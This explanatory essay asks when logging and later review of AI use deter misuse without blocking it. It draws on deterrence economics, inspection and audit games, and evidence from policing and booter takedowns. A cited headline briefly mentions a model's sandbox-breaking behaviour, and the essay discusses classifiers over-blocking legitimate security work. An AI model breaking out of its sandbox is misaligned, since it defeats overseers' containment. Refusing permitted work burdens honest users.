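# When detection without prevention is enough to deter misuse of AI systems

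## What does it mean to detect misuse without preventing it?

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, for example through fraud, propaganda, breaking into computer networks or work on weapons. It does not include accidents or incompetence. A provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it, can try to stop misuse before it happens. It can also let a request through, keep a record, and act against the user once it notices something wrong. How well this second approach works depends on whether the risk of being caught deters people, and on how much damage those who aren't deterred do before anyone notices.

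*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" A security professional might ask this to find the weak points before a criminal does, but a thief might type the same words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faces this problem in its rules for cybersecurity requests. Penetration testing, an attack on a computer system with its owner's permission, involves the same steps as a real attack. According to Anthropic, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the wording of a request seldom shows either.

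The provider can respond in four ways. It can train the model to refuse. It can run a classifier, a separate AI system that screens the conversation and blocks whatever looks dangerous. It can answer only users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Or it can answer, log the exchange and review it later. Anthropic combines all four. On Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, classifiers block penetration testing and the writing of exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The person with the network question then gets an answer from Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

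Blocking requests based on their text alone also stops people who mean no harm. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security professional Helton describes being blocked this way, then getting approval for dual-use security work a few days after he applied. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared had been stopping harmless users. Even after vetting security workers, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* generally requires them to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

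### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors have long distinguished preventive controls from detective ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines both in its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, last revised in 2025. A preventive control is meant to avoid an unwanted event before it occurs, while a detective control is meant to discover the event afterwards and correct it in time. GAO adds that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the problem is corrected, so a log does little for the victim if nobody reads it until the money is gone.

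An AI provider can prevent misuse by refusing requests, blocking them with classifiers, vetting users or withholding a model altogether. It can detect misuse by logging activity, reviewing it later and tracing outputs back to users. A single tool can do both. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey of techniques from the time of GPT-4, describes how a provider can flag a user who repeatedly trips an input filter, and then warn that user, reduce their access or ban them. The filter blocks each input, and the pattern of blocks is evidence that the user may be attempting misuse.

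GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the cheapest way to limit fraud and improper payments. That advice suits an agency that can check a claimant's eligibility against records before it pays. A provider looking at the network question often has no such record, and blocking the question without one harms its honest customers.

### Deterrence, disruption and interdiction

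Detection can reduce harm in three ways, and public discussion of AI misuse often runs them together.

Deterrence means that a would-be misuser does not try, because the expected penalty outweighs the expected gain. For example, an office worker might think of asking a chatbot how to get into a colleague's mailbox, then drop the idea when she remembers that the account is in her name and her employer can read the log. Her belief about the chance of detection stopped her, whatever the real chance was. Deterring people can conflict with catching them, because a monitor that nobody has heard of cannot deter anyone, but secrecy can make monitoring more effective. Anderljung and Hazell point out that monitoring often works best when its details, and sometimes even its existence, stay private, since drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there.

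Disruption means that detection interrupts someone who was not deterred. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* reported two cases. In one, Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America, which hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI banned the accounts, which took a tool away from the operators, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaigns had already spread propaganda through social media and news outlets.

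Interdiction is disruption that comes early enough to stop the harm. Anderljung and Hazell imagine a drug-discovery model that users can reach only through the provider's servers, with a log of every output and who requested it. If someone used the model to design a poison, the log could let the police step in before an attack. They would have time because a design hurts nobody until someone has made the substance and released it. A real case may be among the attempts that Anthropic made public in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), the company had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. It is unknown whether the research would have produced a weapon or whether blocking it saved anyone.

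### Why ban counts do not measure deterrence

Providers publish accounts of the misuse they disrupt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks to fraud. Anthropic says that these are the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. But readers could learn little about deterrence even from a complete list of bans, because it would omit people who considered misuse, decided against it and never sent a request. It would also omit people whose misuse went unnoticed, since their requests look like everyone else's in the provider's statistics.

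The number of bans is roughly the number of people tempted, times the share of them who try, times the share of those whom the provider notices and bans. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people are tempted. In the first year, 600 of them try and the provider bans 30% of those, which makes 180 bans. By the second year, people have heard that the provider is watching, so only 300 try. The provider has also become better at spotting misuse and bans 60% of them, so the published number of bans is still 180 even though misuse has halved. If the provider had still banned only 30%, bans would have fallen to 90, and an outsider could easily have mistaken the drop for weaker enforcement.

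The share of misuse that goes unnoticed is also a practical problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation immediately after each of its own answers. The method revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified. Better detection can therefore raise the number of bans even when users' behaviour has not changed.

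A lack of detected misuse is also hard to interpret. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train a rival). Fable's stricter safeguards may have stopped misusers at the first request. Misusers may also have stayed away, found the older models good enough, or used the new ones without being noticed. Only staying away out of fear of the consequences would count as deterrence, and the report doesn't include enough information to tell these explanations apart.

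To observe deterrence, a researcher needs two groups that differ only in how likely they think they are to be caught, and a measure of wrongdoing that does not depend on catching people. A count of bans has no such comparison group and includes only people who were caught.

### The Misuse Chain

A provider still has to decide where to intervene, and Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain can help. It divides a misuse into three stages. First, someone obtains the capabilities needed to cause harm, both from AI and from elsewhere. Next, the misuse causes harm. Finally, others respond. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter summary of their argument, illustrates the stages with pornographic deepfakes, fabricated sexual images of real people. At the capabilities stage, a developer can block its image generator from producing sexual imagery. At the harm stage, social media platforms can detect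 the images and stop people from sharing them. At the response stage, the provider can revoke the offender's access and a court can punish the offender, partly to deter future offenders.

The chain does not exactly match the auditors' two categories. A log is a detective control, but the provider has to build it in at the capabilities stage, before any harm occurs, or nobody can respond later. Anderljung and Hazell call this amending the misuse, meaning that the measure leaves the act possible but makes it easier to trace.

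Almost every measure against misuse also hinders legitimate use, which the two authors call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to assess it with two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the harm at stake with the benefit at stake:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio describes how well a given measure separates the two:

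Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses it catches ÷ share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

A higher Targetedness Ratio is better. One sentence in the paper inverts the ratio, but the equation is clear. The product of the two ratios is the harm averted divided by the benefit lost, so by this standard a measure is worthwhile when the product is above 1.

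Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers ask the network question. A good answer is worth $10 to a defender, and an attack does $500 of damage. The Value Ratio is (100 ÷ 10,000) × (500 ÷ 10), or 0.5. The provider can either block requests or log and review them. In this invented example, blocking catches more attackers and stops them before they do any damage, but it also turns away nearly half the defenders. Review catches fewer attackers, and only after half the damage is done, but it rarely affects defenders.

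| | Blocking | Logging and review |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers caught | 90% | 60% |
| Defenders caught by mistake | 45% | 1% |
| Damage averted per attacker caught | 100% | 50% |
| Value lost per defender caught | 100% | 100% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 2 | 30 |
| Product of the two ratios | 1 | 15 |
| Net gain at $500 per attack | $0 | $14,000 |
| Net gain at $50,000 per attack | $4,455,000 | $1,499,000 |

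If each attack does $500 of damage, blocking only breaks even and review is clearly better. At $50,000 an attack, blocking is better. Review still has by far the better ratio, but it lets through $3.5 million of damage, compared with $500,000 for blocking. The ratios measure how much harm a provider averts for each unit of benefit it gives up, not how much harm remains. They also don't obviously account for deterrence. A measure gets credit for the misuses it catches, so it gets none for the office worker who never asked about the mailbox. If logging scares off many people like her, the calculation undervalues it by an amount that is hard to observe.

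### When to restrict capabilities instead

Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene late in the chain where possible, because more is known about the act by then. When the network question arrives, the provider has only the question to judge by. A week later there may be a record of what the user did with the answer, and perhaps a complaint from the network's owner. Someone who judges then will mistake fewer defenders for thieves. Anderljung and Hazell observe that societies mostly treat intentional harm this way, and that police spend more effort finding and punishing crimes than pre-empting them. They also list exceptions, such as the international treaties on chemical weapons and the built-in limits on where commercial drones can fly.

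The earlier version of *Protecting society from AI misuse* names three conditions that favour restricting capabilities instead. Its summary requires "some or all" of them to hold, without explaining how to weigh one against another. The journal version (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) keeps the same three.

One condition is that measures later in the chain do not work well enough. The authors use nuclear weapons as an example. Defending against them is difficult and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so states try to limit who has the weapons at all. This condition is hard to check for AI misuse, because judging whether later measures are failing requires some idea of how many people they deter.

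Another is that the harm is large. It may be large relative to the benefit, as with an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, or large in absolute terms even when the benefits are larger. For example, researchers who reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery model used a 2015 laptop to generate more than 40,000 candidate toxins within hours. The authors accept that such models may do more good than harm, but still think the danger justifies an expensive effort to design a precise restriction.

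The remaining condition is that there is a restriction precise enough to burden misusers and leave most other people alone. A crude keyword filter doesn't meet this condition. A provider comes closer if it watches how users behave over many requests and reduces access only for those who keep producing suspect material. For the network question, precision depends on knowing who is asking. When Anthropic set its rules for Fable 5, it expected to block penetration testing only until it had better ways to limit it to people it had reason to trust.

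## How can the risk of being caught stop someone from acting?

Someone tempted to misuse an AI system can weigh what they stand to gain against what they might lose. The standard economic account of that choice comes from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of Gary Becker's 1968 essay. In his account, people commit crimes when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

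### Becker's condition

Suppose a misuse brings a person a gain G, and with probability p they suffer a penalty S for it. They end up with G − S if the penalty falls and with G if it doesn't. On average they get

p × (G − S) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × S

Someone who refrains gets nothing. So a risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, refrains when

p × S > G

For example, a fraudster could make $2,000 with a chatbot's help and would lose $20,000 if a court convicted him. His break-even probability of conviction is 2,000 ÷ 20,000, or 10%. If he puts the chance of conviction at 15%, the expected penalty is $3,000 and he doesn't commit the fraud. If he puts it at 5%, the expected penalty is $1,000 and he commits it.

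Suppose a user can make $2,000 by misusing an AI system, and the only penalty is losing an account that costs $20 to replace. Even if the provider is certain to notice him, he comes out $1,980 ahead, so better monitoring can't deter him.

If detection also takes away the gain, for instance because the provider cuts him off before the victim has paid, he refrains when p × S > (1 − p) × G. With the $20,000 penalty, the break-even probability falls slightly, to about 9%. With only the $20 account at stake, it is about 99%, so cutting people off in time can deter those with almost nothing to lose, but only if it hardly ever fails.

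The p in these formulas is the chance of a penalty, which can be much smaller than the chance that someone notices. Becker defines it as the share of offences that end in a conviction. Suppose a provider notices half of all frauds and can link 40% of those to a real person, and a quarter of those people are punished. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. The fraudster who needed a 10% risk to stay honest therefore goes ahead.

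Deterrence also depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, points out that authorities seldom publish the odds of punishment and that people sometimes inflate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. A provider might hope that a harsh penalty will make people think it is watching closely. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this idea with 675 people who played a game in groups of three. One player could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of catching the taker, from 25% to 85%, and a higher chance cost more. The first player knew the penalty but had to guess the chance of being caught, and could earn money by guessing right.

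When a player had chosen the penalty, the monitors watched more closely if it was high, but the would-be takers' average guess of how closely they were watched hardly changed with the size of the penalty. Each group played only once, so nobody could learn from experience, and the guesses might become more accurate in a longer game. Still, the experiment is little evidence that users will feel more closely watched if a provider announces tougher penalties.

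People also differ in how they feel about risk. A 20% chance of losing $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing $500 both cost $200 on average. According to Shavell, a risk-averse person fears the first more, because losing $1,000 feels more than twice as bad as losing $500. Someone who enjoys risk fears the second more. Judges have often said that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and Becker concluded that if this is true, offenders must like risk. Another explanation, from Shavell, is that people may be unable to pay large penalties. This fits the fraudster with the $20 account, who has no reason to fear a fine that nobody can collect.

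### When a bigger penalty can't make up for a small risk

If authorities catch only some offenders, they can punish those more heavily to compensate. Shavell gives the rule for risk-neutral people:

optimal fine = harm ÷ probability of having to pay it

If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities fine one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. Each act then costs the offender $1,000 on average, as if he had to pay for the damage every time.

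Under this rule, someone who would gain $1,500 still goes ahead, and in Shavell's framework he should, because he gains more than others lose. That makes sense for a factory whose products are worth more than the damage from its smoke, but less sense for fraud, where most people would not count the thief's profit as a benefit to society. Deterring a thief who would gain $2,000 takes a fine above G ÷ p, which is $8,000 at a 25% risk of being caught.

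The rule also seems to make the law cheaper to enforce. Suppose people have $10,000 each, and offenders face a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. If the fine rises to $10,000 and the chance falls to 1%, the expected penalty is still $100, but the authorities need far fewer investigators. An AI provider could likewise read very few logs and ask for severe punishment whenever it found misuse.

Raising the fine to make up for a low chance of punishment fails if the offender cannot pay. In Shavell's example, a person with $5,000 would gain $100 from an act and faces a 1% chance of punishment. Taking everything he owns gives an expected penalty of only $50, so no fine can deter him. Similarly, a $4,000 fine at a 25% risk means an expected penalty of $100, not $1,000, if the offender owns only $400. An offender who lives where no court will act against him is even harder to deter, because his chance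 of punishment is close to zero and the required fine has no upper limit.

States can imprison people when a fine is too small to deter them, although prison costs the public money. A provider can't imprison anyone, but it can close an account, or tell the police what it knows and hope that they act.

A large multiplier causes other difficulties. Many people think it unfair to punish a minor act severely just because most offenders escape. Shavell gives the example of littering, where a $10 or $20 fine might seem fair but the formula could require $200. Enforcers also make mistakes, and a larger penalty does more harm to an innocent person. A provider that relied on rare but severe penalties would sometimes impose one on a security professional whose work looked like an attack. Finally, the formula requires an estimate of p, which a provider can't make if it knows how many users it has banned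 but not how many it has missed.

### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed. In practice, somebody decides how often to look based on how much misuse they expect to find. Game theorists model this with the inspection game, which the political scientist George Tsebelis popularized as a criticism of Becker's approach.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the basic game, in which a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. In the same game with invented figures for an AI provider, a user stands to gain $2,000 from misuse and faces a $20,000 penalty if caught. Reviewing a session costs the provider $20, and catching a misuser is worth $500 to it.

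| | Provider reviews | Provider does not review |
|---|---|---|
| User misuses the system | User loses $18,000; provider gains $480 | User gains $2,000; provider gets $0 |
| User behaves | User gets $0; provider loses $20 | Both get $0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the provider reviewed every session, nobody would misuse the system, and the provider would waste $20 on each review. If it stopped reviewing, misuse would become worthwhile. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this to a penalty kick in football, where a goalkeeper would soon learn to anticipate a kicker who always shot to the left. Both sides have to be unpredictable, so each chooses at random.

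The game is in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing how often it makes each choice. Let x be the share of users who misuse the system. A review then earns the provider 500x − 20 dollars on average. This is zero when x is 4%, and at that point the provider doesn't mind whether it reviews or not. Let y be the share of sessions that it reviews. Misuse then earns the user 2,000 − 20,000y dollars, which is zero when y is 10%. In general:

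share of users who misuse = cost of a review ÷ value of a catch

share of sessions reviewed = user's gain ÷ penalty

The second ratio is Becker's break-even probability again. The first ratio contains neither the gain nor the penalty. If the penalty doubles to $40,000, the provider reviews only 5% of sessions, because that is enough to keep misuse from rising, and misuse stays at 4%. But if software cuts the cost of a review from $20 to $2, misuse falls to 0.4%. According to this model, a provider that wants less misuse should make review cheaper, since harsher penalties would only reduce the number of sessions it needs to review.

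Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Some players could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. With the payoffs they used, theft should have stayed at 50% whatever the punishment, while inspection should have fallen from 83% under low punishment to 20% under high punishment. Inspection fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The researchers concluded that punishment deters people because they are less calculating than the theory assumes. But the players learned after every round whether an inspector had checked them, which chatbot users seldom find out.

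Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argued that, even for perfectly rational players, the prediction holds in some inspection games and not in others. For example, if the inspector keeps the fine, a higher fine makes each catch more valuable, so the first ratio above gives less crime. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment on a version of the game in which standard theory does predict that fines deter, and found that they did.

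Ishikawa and Fontanari instead assume that people copy whoever is doing well. In their simulations, crime tends to die out when the penalty is either very high or only slightly larger than the gain, and is most likely to take over in between. But when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering again. A company with a few human reviewers and millions of users is closer to this case, although automated review could change the ratio. Because these results come from simulated imitators, they show that the puzzle depends on the assumptions but give little indication of how large the effect of a penalty would be in practice.

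### Announcing the odds

The provider can do better if it commits to a rate of review and users believe it. Suppose it announces that it will review a random 11% of sessions. The expected penalty is then $2,200, more than the $2,000 gain from misuse, so a risk-neutral user behaves. Without the commitment, 4% of users would have misused the system. The promise is hard to keep, because once everyone behaves, each review costs $20 and finds nothing.

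von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies this for an inspector with a limited number of visits, such as one who checks whether a state is diverting nuclear material. The other side can count the visits. Say there are two days and one visit, and a violation that the inspector catches costs the violator as much as an undetected one would earn. The inspector should then visit on the first day with a probability of only one third. If he uses up his visit on the first day, the second is free for cheating, so he usually saves it. When the inspector can commit to his random schedule in advance, the other side obeys the rules for as long as he has visits left.

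Computer scientists have developed the same idea as "audit games". *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. It can't check every access, so it chooses how likely it is to audit each kind and how severely to punish violations. The employee then picks the most attractive violation. Punishment also hurts the hospital, since a fearful workplace is less productive. The paper provides an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal combination of auditing and punishment. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several kinds of audit, such as human auditors' time and automated log analysis, where some auditors may lack the expertise or authority to check certain records.

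Blocki and colleagues want an audit scheme to be effective even when the adversary knows how it works. This is compatible with keeping some monitoring details secret, because a provider can publish how often it checks without revealing where. Drivers who know that one road in ten has a speed camera, but not which roads, have a reason to slow down everywhere.

Committing to audit probabilities in advance also restores the effect of penalties. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses an agency that checks benefit claims, where many applicants may lie. The agency announces its audit probabilities, and the paper assumes that applicants then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. Even under this assumption, raising the penalty or cutting the cost of an audit never leaves the agency worse off.

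The models of Das and colleagues and of Ishikawa and Fontanari assume that an offender who is certain to be caught would choose not to offend. In Das and colleagues' model, the penalty is at least as large as the payment the liar wants, and in the basic inspection game it is larger than the gain from crime. The fraudster with the $20 account doesn't meet this assumption, because he misuses the system however often the provider checks. Even the best review schedule can only help to interrupt him.

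### Before the act, after the act or after the harm

When penalties can't deter, someone may have to step in earlier. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three points at which the law can intervene. The law can prevent the act, as when a fence keeps people from polluting a reservoir. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when the authorities fine a hotel for having no sprinklers although there has been no fire. Or it can make the person responsible pay after harm occurs.

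For Shavell, the choice between intervening early and waiting depends on three things, one of which is who knows more about the danger. If the authorities know less than the person acting, it is better to wait, because the harm provides evidence. For example, they might not know whether a man carrying a gun means to threaten anyone, so they could let people carry guns but punish those who brandish them. The question about hacking a network is similar, since the user knows why they are asking and the provider doesn't. If the authorities know more, early intervention is better. They might ban an insecticide because they know it causes cancer and farmers don't know this.

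Prevention becomes more attractive when offenders are hard to catch or have little to lose, because penalties are then less likely to deter them. Shavell shows that punishing an act can deter people when punishing only the harm it causes would not. Suppose an act earns someone $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the law punishes him only when harm occurs, the penalty must exceed $500 to deter him, which works only if he has that much to lose. If the law punishes the act every time, a penalty just above $50 is enough. This assumes that the authorities notice every such act, so an AI provider that misses most misuse would lose much of this advantage.

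The third is cost. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a police patrol, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive. Waiting until harm occurs saves money because most dangerous behaviour doesn't cause any. Shavell suggests that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they judged every careless act instead of only those that injured someone.

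The table applies his scheme to AI misuse.

| When | Legal example | Counterpart for an AI provider | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Fencing a reservoir | Refusing, blocking or vetting | Penalties are unlikely or too small, and the barrier is cheap and hits the right people |
| After the act, before harm | Fining a hotel without sprinklers | Banning or reporting a user after reviewing logs | The provider can see the act, and possible harm exceeds what the user could pay |
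| After the harm | Making a careless driver pay damages | Helping a victim or the police to trace the user | The harm reveals who did what, and that person has enough to lose |

Anderljung and Hazell take a similar view of when to restrict AI capabilities, since they also consider whether later measures work and whether a restriction is precise. Shavell adds a reason why very large harms call for early action even when the culprit is easy to find. A fire in a cinema or an accident at a nuclear power plant can do far more damage than the owner of the building or plant could pay for, so the threat of having to pay deters too little. He calls his explanations of why the law takes the form it does largely conjectural, but this one follows from the limit on what an offender can lose.

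He also explains why the law often combines methods. A fire inspector can easily check whether a restaurant has sprinklers, but can't watch for oily rags in its cupboards. So safety rules require the sprinklers, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages the owner to deal with the rags. A provider can likewise block the few requests it can confidently recognise as dangerous, and rely on logs and penalties for the rest.

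### How much harm remains

To decide where blocking is worth it, a provider needs to compare the harm that detection leaves behind with the burden that blocking would add. Unlike Anderljung and Hazell's ratios, the following test includes the people whom the risk of being caught scares off:

harm remaining = attempts × share not deterred × share not interdicted × harm per act

Here "attempts" means the number of acts that people would try if they faced no risk. The share not deterred consists of acts for which the gain exceeds the expected penalty, as the person sees it. The share not interdicted is the part of the actual misuse that the provider, the police or anyone else fails to stop in time. Prevention pays when

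share of the remaining harm that it removes × harm remaining > cost to honest users

The figures in this example are invented. A thousand people each plan one act of misuse. The risk of being caught deters 90% of them, and the provider stops half of the rest. Blocking would remove 80% of the remaining harm and cost honest users $5 million in lost work.

| | Harm of $10,000 per act | Harm of $1 billion per act |
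|---|---|---|
| Would-be acts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Not deterred | 100 | 100 |
| Not interdicted | 50 | 50 |
| Harm remaining | $500,000 | $50 billion |
| Harm that blocking removes | $400,000 | $40 billion |
| Cost to honest users | $5 million | $5 million |
| Does blocking pay? | No | Yes |

Detection deters 95% of would-be acts in both columns. That is enough when each act does $10,000 of damage, but far too little when each does $1 billion. Blocking becomes worth its cost when the damage per act reaches $125,000. At $1 billion per act, detection alone would be enough only if fewer than one in 160,000 would-be acts still went ahead.

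In the formula, deterrence and interdiction can also substitute for each other. The provider could halve the remaining harm by deterring 95% of people instead of 90%, or by interdicting three quarters of those who aren't deterred instead of half. Which is easier depends on who those undeterred people are. If they use throwaway accounts, a bigger penalty won't deter them, and faster detection is the better option.

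To estimate the value of blocking, the provider has to use the average harm of the acts that deterrence fails to stop, which may be very different from the average across everyone who was tempted. The people who go ahead are those with the most to gain, the least to lose or the greatest confidence that nobody will notice, and they may also do more damage than the people who were deterred. Suppose that 45 of the 50 remaining acts do $10,000 of harm each, but the other five are the work of skilled groups and do $2 million each. The remaining harm is then $10.45 million, rather than the $500,000 it would be if every act did $10,000. If blocking removes 80% of that harm, it prevents about $8.4 million, which is now more than blocking costs.

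Prevention has a similar problem, because a user who gets a refusal may open an account with another company or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computer where the developer can't see it. If he then commits the same fraud, blocking him hasn't reduced the harm, but it has still hindered the honest users who were blocked along with him.

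## Does a higher risk of being caught reduce crime, offline and online?

In Becker's condition, doubling the chance of a penalty deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the penalty. Studies of real offenders suggest that the chance matters more. In *Deterrence*, which builds on his 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that people respond to the certainty of being caught and much less to the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed economists' research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to harsher punishment. They called the overall evidence for deterrence mixed.

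### Longer sentences and more police

Adult courts punish most crimes more often and more harshly than juvenile courts do. If that strongly deterred people, offending should drop abruptly when young people come under the adult courts. Nagin describes a study of Florida crime histories that looked for such a drop at age 18 and found almost none. A national survey found that young men expected more punishment once they reached that age. On average, they put the chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

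California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one such conviction. But the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence deters few people, if any.

The best evidence on policing comes from events that changed the number of officers for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is in sight, changed less. In Washington, D.C., terror alerts in 2002 and 2003 brought more police to the area around the National Mall, and crime there fell.

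Criminologists have also run randomised trials of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places where most crime happens. In Minneapolis, half of all calls to the police came from 3% of addresses and intersections. Researchers there doubled patrols at some hot spots but not at others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. When the criminologist Anthony Braga reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven showed significant reductions, and he found no sign that much crime had moved to neighbouring streets. Because the nine studies covered different tactics and crimes, they don't provide a single figure for the effect of a higher risk of being caught. They also measured displacement only to nearby areas. Moving elsewhere is easier for an AI user, who can switch providers in seconds, than for a drug dealer, who has to find another place where customers will come.

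Nagin distinguishes between police as sentinels, whose visible presence stops people from attempting a crime, and police as apprehension agents, who catch people afterwards. He thinks most deterrence comes from the sentinel role, and he found little sign that faster responses to calls or better investigations make arrests more likely. Reviewing an AI system's logs the next day resembles an investigation more than a patrol. If the comparison holds, a provider would deter more people by making its monitoring visible when users are tempted to misuse the system than by improving reviews that users never see.

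Almost all of Nagin's evidence concerns the chance of arrest, not of conviction. One possible reason that chance matters so much is that people can lose their standing with family, friends and employers because of an arrest alone, whatever a court decides later. If a provider bans a user without learning his name, he loses none of that standing.

Being caught must still lead to some unpleasant consequence. In a randomised trial with people who owed court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of jail was a powerful reason to pay, even when the time in jail would be short. The threat worked because it was likely to be carried out.

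### What people believe about the risk

In a review of research on perceived risk, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. In surveys, people who think punishment is likely also report fewer offences or less intention to offend. But it is hard to tell from a survey whether the belief or the behaviour came first, because someone who has broken the law many times without being punished has good reason to think the risk is low.

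People's beliefs don't always follow the real risk, as the Red Cross experiment showed. Some people don't know that an act is a crime. *Booters* are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that many booter customers wrongly believe that using one is legal. These customers have no reason to fear the police, no matter how many investigators are working on booters.

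A small increase in the risk of being caught might have a large effect on crime when people think the risk is very low. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) relays this argument from the economist Steven Durlauf and Nagin, who base it on people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. The argument would explain why an advertisement about the risk of arrest could change behaviour even if it barely changed the real risk.

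### Warning banners on decoy computers

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested whether a warning alone could deter hackers. They set up computers solely to be attacked, only some of which displayed a warning banner once an intruder had broken in. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768. The experiments ran for 131 days and six months respectively, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*.

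The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or break in less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders continue but limit what they do. When intruders came back to the same computer, the banner shortened their visits less if the computer had a fast connection, which may have made it worth more to them.

Maimon and other colleagues later ran an experiment using 300 internet addresses at a large American university. A warning banner made no significant difference to whether intruders explored the computer or changed its file permissions, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates warning banners as ineffective, though it reports a small effect on how long intruders stay.

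These results may understate the effect of a warning on people. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) note in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that, according to critics, the experiments could not distinguish people from automated programs, which can't fear the police. The banner also appeared only after the break-in, when a human intruder had already decided to take the risk. An intruder who had hidden his identity may not have believed the threat.

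### Police action against attack-for-hire websites

Booters provide better evidence, because researchers can count attacks without catching any attackers. Many booters send their traffic through badly configured servers that amplify it. Researchers run decoys of these servers and record each attack that tries to use them. They can also collect the running attack totals that many booters publish to attract customers.

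*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used the decoys to estimate how many attacks to expect each week from mid-2016 to April 2019, given the season and the rising trend. It found five periods when attacks fell significantly below that level and matched them to events in the news. Vu and colleagues applied a similar method to two later waves of takedowns, using four datasets.

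| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
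| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| US authorities seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | – |

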